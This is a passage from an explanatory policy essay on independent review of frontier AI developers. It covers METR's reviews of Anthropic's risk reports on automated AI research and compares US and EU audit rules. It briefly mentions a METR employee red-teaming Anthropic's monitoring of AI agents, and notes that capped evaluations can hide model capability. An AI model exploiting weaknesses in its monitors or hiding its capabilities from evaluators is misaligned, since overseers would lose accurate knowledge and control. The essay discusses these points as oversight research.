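METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and the model had been public for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

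METR published the review on 8 May, about three months after the model's release, so events in those months also provided a rough check on the survey's forecast. The check is weaker for AI research than for other sciences, because the first signs of automated AI research would probably appear inside a developer, out of public view.

METR rated none of the nine objections "critical", meaning likely to change its view of the main conclusion, but it acknowledged that some might have received that rating without this outside evidence. A reader who saw only the ratings could easily think that METR trusted the survey more than it did.

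### What Anthropic was expected to correct

METR sent Anthropic a list of objections on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent both an original review, which covered Anthropic's report as it stood, and an updated version, which accounted for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

In the most important correction, Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees it had contacted had never directly said that Opus 4.6 fell below the threshold, but "was clearly answering something different". Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one had not answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to clarify this and add the word "modest".

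Both corrections changed how Anthropic described the survey, but not the survey itself or the argument based on it. Anthropic would have needed new evidence or a better argument to answer the other seven objections.

METR rightly advises people to read the original review. The original summary describes Anthropic's miscounting of an answer as a significant problem, while the updated summary reports no problems with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated version does not mention the miscount until the appendix.

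Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it let METR publish it and redacted nothing. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit Anthropic's control to redactions.

Anthropic still had a veto over METR's October review of a different section of the August report, the one on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

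### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used an updated threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches when it doubles the pace of progress. The update addressed METR's objection that research could speed up dangerously without full automation. But METR's review probably did not prompt the change, because Anthropic had put a version of this threshold in its policy in February, before the review began.

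Anthropic said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It also said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less certain in the private version it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

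METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold".

A factor of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, too close to tell which side the true figure is on. When METR later estimated the speed-up from benchmark scores, it got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's "not yet" may have been its honest best guess, but the public version omitted the doubt that METR could read in the private one. Anthropic similarly reported a clear "no" from the February survey, although one person hadn't answered.

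An early warning is most useful before anyone is certain that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability, and Anthropic could have responded the same way to a plausible crossing.

### Better evidence that fewer people can see

METR reviewed the August section as part of an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In May, it had recommended tracking measures such as algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received historical data for this investigation on efficiency, spending on AI agents and scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff about 15 times.

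The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

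For example, suppose half the time needed to improve a model is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. If the staff work becomes 12 times faster and the waiting time stays the same, the whole process becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times faster. An employee could then accurately report a twelvefold gain although the company's progress had less than doubled.

METR gave little weight to staff answers in February, when they made a model look less capable, and again in October, when they made one look much more capable. This suggests that METR was judging the method rather than the result.

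METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had been able to explain in detail why the evidence from the February survey was weak. Its evidence in November was much stronger, but readers had to take more of its conclusion on trust.

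Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, ETV Bharat reports. The second reason is about safety as well as business, but it would apply to almost any detailed evidence of a speed-up.

### No changed decision on record

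No public record shows that Anthropic delayed, restricted or withdrew a model because of any of these five reviews. The February review changed how METR expected Anthropic to describe a survey. The November review gave the public a different view of whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but Anthropic didn't have to accept that view.

That doesn't mean Anthropic ignored the reviews. METR agreed both times that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, so it had little reason to call for a model's withdrawal. The reviews also came late. Opus 4.6 was already on sale when the first one began, and by November Anthropic had finished training two more internal models after the cutoff date of its August report.

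The disagreement over whether Anthropic has doubled the pace of progress is the most likely to change a decision. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor all of its AI development by the time it reaches that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood, along with new safety measures, in the coming weeks. Anthropic would still decide for itself whether it had crossed the threshold.

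The threat scenario METR received also limited its review. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but it didn't investigate this in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons. If Anthropic was wrong, a model might speed up weapons research while the AI research section still showed a low risk.

Testing a system directly can reveal problems that nobody has written about. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A reviewer who only reads a report depends much more on what the developer thought to look for.

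Earlier review would help with some of these problems. METR could have suggested a "<1%" option and neutral wording with almost no effort if it had seen the survey before the employees did. By the time it saw the questions in March, the employees had answered them and Opus 4.6 was already in use.

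## What independence do laws and standards require?

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. A law can require outside review without the developer's consent, but the American laws passed so far either leave it optional or limit it to checking whether the developer followed its own policy.

### Following a policy and having a good one

Suppose the developer in the invented hacking test has published a safety framework that promises to give the model one attempt at each of the 40 exercises and to add new safeguards if the score reaches 30%. The model scores 25%. An auditor reads the logs, confirms that the team allowed one attempt at each exercise and counted correctly, and reports full compliance. The report is accurate, but the auditor had no reason to ask whether one attempt was a sensible choice. The next table shows how a different question could produce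 a very different finding. The 45% in the table is also invented.

| Question for the outsider | What the outsider does | Finding in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Compares the framework with logs and other records | Yes. The team did what it promised |
| Is the framework good enough? | Judges the threat scenario, elicitation, scoring rule and threshold | No. A real novice could try each exercise ten times |
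| What can the model do? | Runs a test with its own settings | With ten attempts per exercise, the model solves 18 of 40, or 45% |

A compliance audit therefore doesn't examine the developer's assumptions, but it can still be useful. An auditor with access to internal records could establish whether OpenAI kept its promise about halting development when Astra reached Critical, which outsiders can't determine from the company's announcements.

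Compliance audits also give developers a reason to promise less. If an auditor will check every promise, a company's lawyers will probably prefer a commitment to "appropriate elicitation", which is hard to break, over a commitment to 300 hours of elicitation, which the company would break by stopping at 250.

### The rules side by side

The next table gives the position in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because it would create two separate duties.

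| Rule and status | Must developers use an outsider? | Who chooses and pays? | What counts as independent? | What does the outsider examine? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, published in July 2025 | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | The model | Summaries of the developer's framework and model report, where needed to reduce systemic risk |
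| Illinois SB 315: enacted, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | The developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Compliance with the law's framework section | A high-level summary |
| California SB 53, in force, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | The developer, if it uses one | No test | Whatever the developer asks | How far outsiders took part |
| California SB 813: signed, criteria due by 2028 | No | The developer, at market rates | No operational or management dependence; fee doesn't depend on the result | Risks or legal compliance, depending on the job | The state's criteria for verifiers |
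| California AB 1405: signed | No | The client | State standards for registered auditors | Depends on the audit | A register of auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, audit: a bill | Yes, every year | The developer | No financial interest either way; fee doesn't depend on the result | Compliance with the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, verification: a bill | Yes for the largest developers, at least every six months | The developer, from licensed organisations | Rules the Commerce Department would write | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | A summary and a redacted report |
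| White House Accord: voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Promised, but not enforceable | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule | Mainly internal controls | No enforceable duty |

None of these rules has someone else assign the evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing it is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

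According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Code's signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

The first exception depends partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks, so the choice of benchmark can determine whether an outsider tests the model. A low token cap, for example, can hide a stronger model's advantage on long tasks. The second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators. But a developer also influences whether anyone accepts the job, since a qualified evaluator may turn down a contract that offers a week of access and no right to publish.

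The Code does cover some of the developer's assumptions. Its rule on elicitation, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. The hypothetical developer would therefore have to explain why it allowed one attempt when a novice could keep trying. The three American state laws on frontier developers have no comparable rule.

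Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the matter or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer doesn't choose the evaluator or the questions in these evaluations, but the Commission has no duty to evaluate every model.

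### The states

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, otherwise follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework.

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Law firms describe the auditor's job differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the clause, which calls for "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, plus an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency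 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which might lead a reader to expect tests of the model. The clause supports a narrower reading. The auditor will read about risks and safeguards, because a framework must cover them, but doesn't have to decide whether the developer set its thresholds in the right place.

According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a high-level summary.

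The ban on financial interests rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it rules out a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture could probably audit Anthropic if "financial interest" covers only ownership, but probably not if it also covers income from other business. The term can't cover every payment, since the developer has to pay for the audit.

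California and New York have no such requirement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, and to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

In September 2026, California added two laws on who audits and assesses AI. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to assess them. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria.

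Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A developer might do so anyway because, in a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, an audit carried out to a recognized standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This gives a developer a reason to want an audit, but not necessarily a strict one. The agency can suspend or remove a verifier whose conflicts of interest impair its independence, which should discourage the most obvious favours.

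According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. The law the governor signed does not include them. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers will be the verifiers' clients. The agency should record what each side asked for and why it agreed, as with the nuclear industry's comments on the design basis threat.

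### A bill that would reach the assumptions

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to undergo a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself is adequate. Since a framework must state the developer's risk thresholds and how the developer tests against them, the verifier could object to either.

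*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about an earlier draft, called verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves". The bill as introduced doesn't go that far. The verifier must assess the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to run the model. Applicants for a licence must say which benchmarks and methods they would use, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide whether those are good enough. Depending on that decision, verification could involve testing the model or only a careful review of documents.

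The definition of "adequate" can also be disputed. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million. If the verifier accepts the developer's estimate of $2 billion a year in benefits, the model passes. If the true benefit is $400 million, it should fail. The developer would have a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem when it let the cost of defending a plant affect its description of the attackers.

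The bill has several good answers to problems that current evaluators face:

- The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it.
- The report must describe any important limits on what the verifier could see.
- The Under Secretary can read a disputed redaction and rule on whether it is too broad.
- A verifier can lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

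The last rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which partly offsets their interest in pleasing the developer that hired them. The rule matters more because the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

A developer could still reject a verifier's advice. It would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether that was enough. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier or provide access, but no fine just for declining a recommendation. Commerce Department regulations could require some corrections, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

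The bill, H.R. 9925, has not become law. It went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but predicts that divided government will make the timing uncertain.

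### What the White House has asked for

The White House has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which the government reviews frontier models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. Government reviewers may well choose better assumptions than a developer would, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the rules.

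On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor of internal controls could confirm that a safety team had reported a test result to the board without checking whether the test was sound.

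### Standards for the evaluators themselves

Other industries define independence more precisely. ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for organisations that inspect products and installations, such as lifts and pressure vessels. Its 2012 edition divides these organisations into three types.

A **Type A** body is separate from the companies that design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects. A **Type B** body is a distinct department that inspects only for its own parent organisation. A **Type C** body belongs to an organisation that may design or supply such items, and it can also work for outside clients. It must keep inspection separate from design and supply, so that nobody inspects an item they helped to make.

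A developer's own testing department could at best be Type B or C. A consulting firm that sells a developer's products while evaluating its models looks more like Type C than Type A. Readers would learn more from these labels than from "third-party". Type A would need some adjustment for AI, though, because it bans evaluators from using the items they inspect, and AI evaluators often use the models they test in their own work. Read literally, the ban might exclude almost everyone qualified.

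Even a Type A body can be paid by its client and depend on repeat business. The standard forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results, but it doesn't stop the client from choosing the inspection body. Some of Gujarat's audit firms might have met the formal requirements for Type A.

AI evaluators have begun to write their own standards, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which relies largely on disclosure. A future edition could cover job offers as well as current jobs, and a law could require auditors to make all the disclosures the standard lists.

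### Should outside evaluation be compulsory?

Critics of mandates argue that evaluation methods aren't ready. The auditor in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI evaluators haven't agreed on harnesses, token budgets or scoring rules. A law that prescribed a method could also preserve a mistake, such as a token cap too low to show what the best models can do.

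Lawmakers can require an evaluation without prescribing its method. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. The EU Code's "state of the art" requirement is similarly flexible. This flexibility makes it easier to keep up with new methods, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which methods count. The field's immaturity is a weaker objection to compliance audits, since an auditor can check whether a company kept a clear promise without settling how best to test for hacking. That may be a good reason to begin with compliance audits, but not to rely on them alone.

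The shortage of evaluators is more serious. Suppose five companies needed a verifier's report every six months. METR's investigation of research speed at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so the ten reports needed each year would take 110 weeks, enough to keep two teams busy all year. A full assessment would also cover weapons, hacking and safeguards, so the workload would be larger. Illinois has allowed time for the field to grow by starting in 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government licensed the first one with room for clients. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

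Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, wants a "harmonized national approach". This aim is reasonable, but the complaint is weaker for laws on frontier developers than for AI law in general, because the three state laws on frontier developers share a template and only Illinois requires an audit. A national rule could also be strict. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

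The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate". If the developer decides when it is appropriate, a company with something to hide can decline. A mandate matters most for such a company, even if it changes little at a developer that already invites outside evaluators.

The objection that compulsory audits become box-ticking has the best evidence behind it, since Gujarat's produced many false reports. Most of the false reporting disappeared when researchers kept the mandate but changed the auditors' incentives, using random assignment, payment from a central fund and routine re-checks. The laws passed so far have copied the mandate or the register of auditors, but none of those three changes. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to re-checks, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but the developer could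 still choose and pay the verifier whose work was under review.
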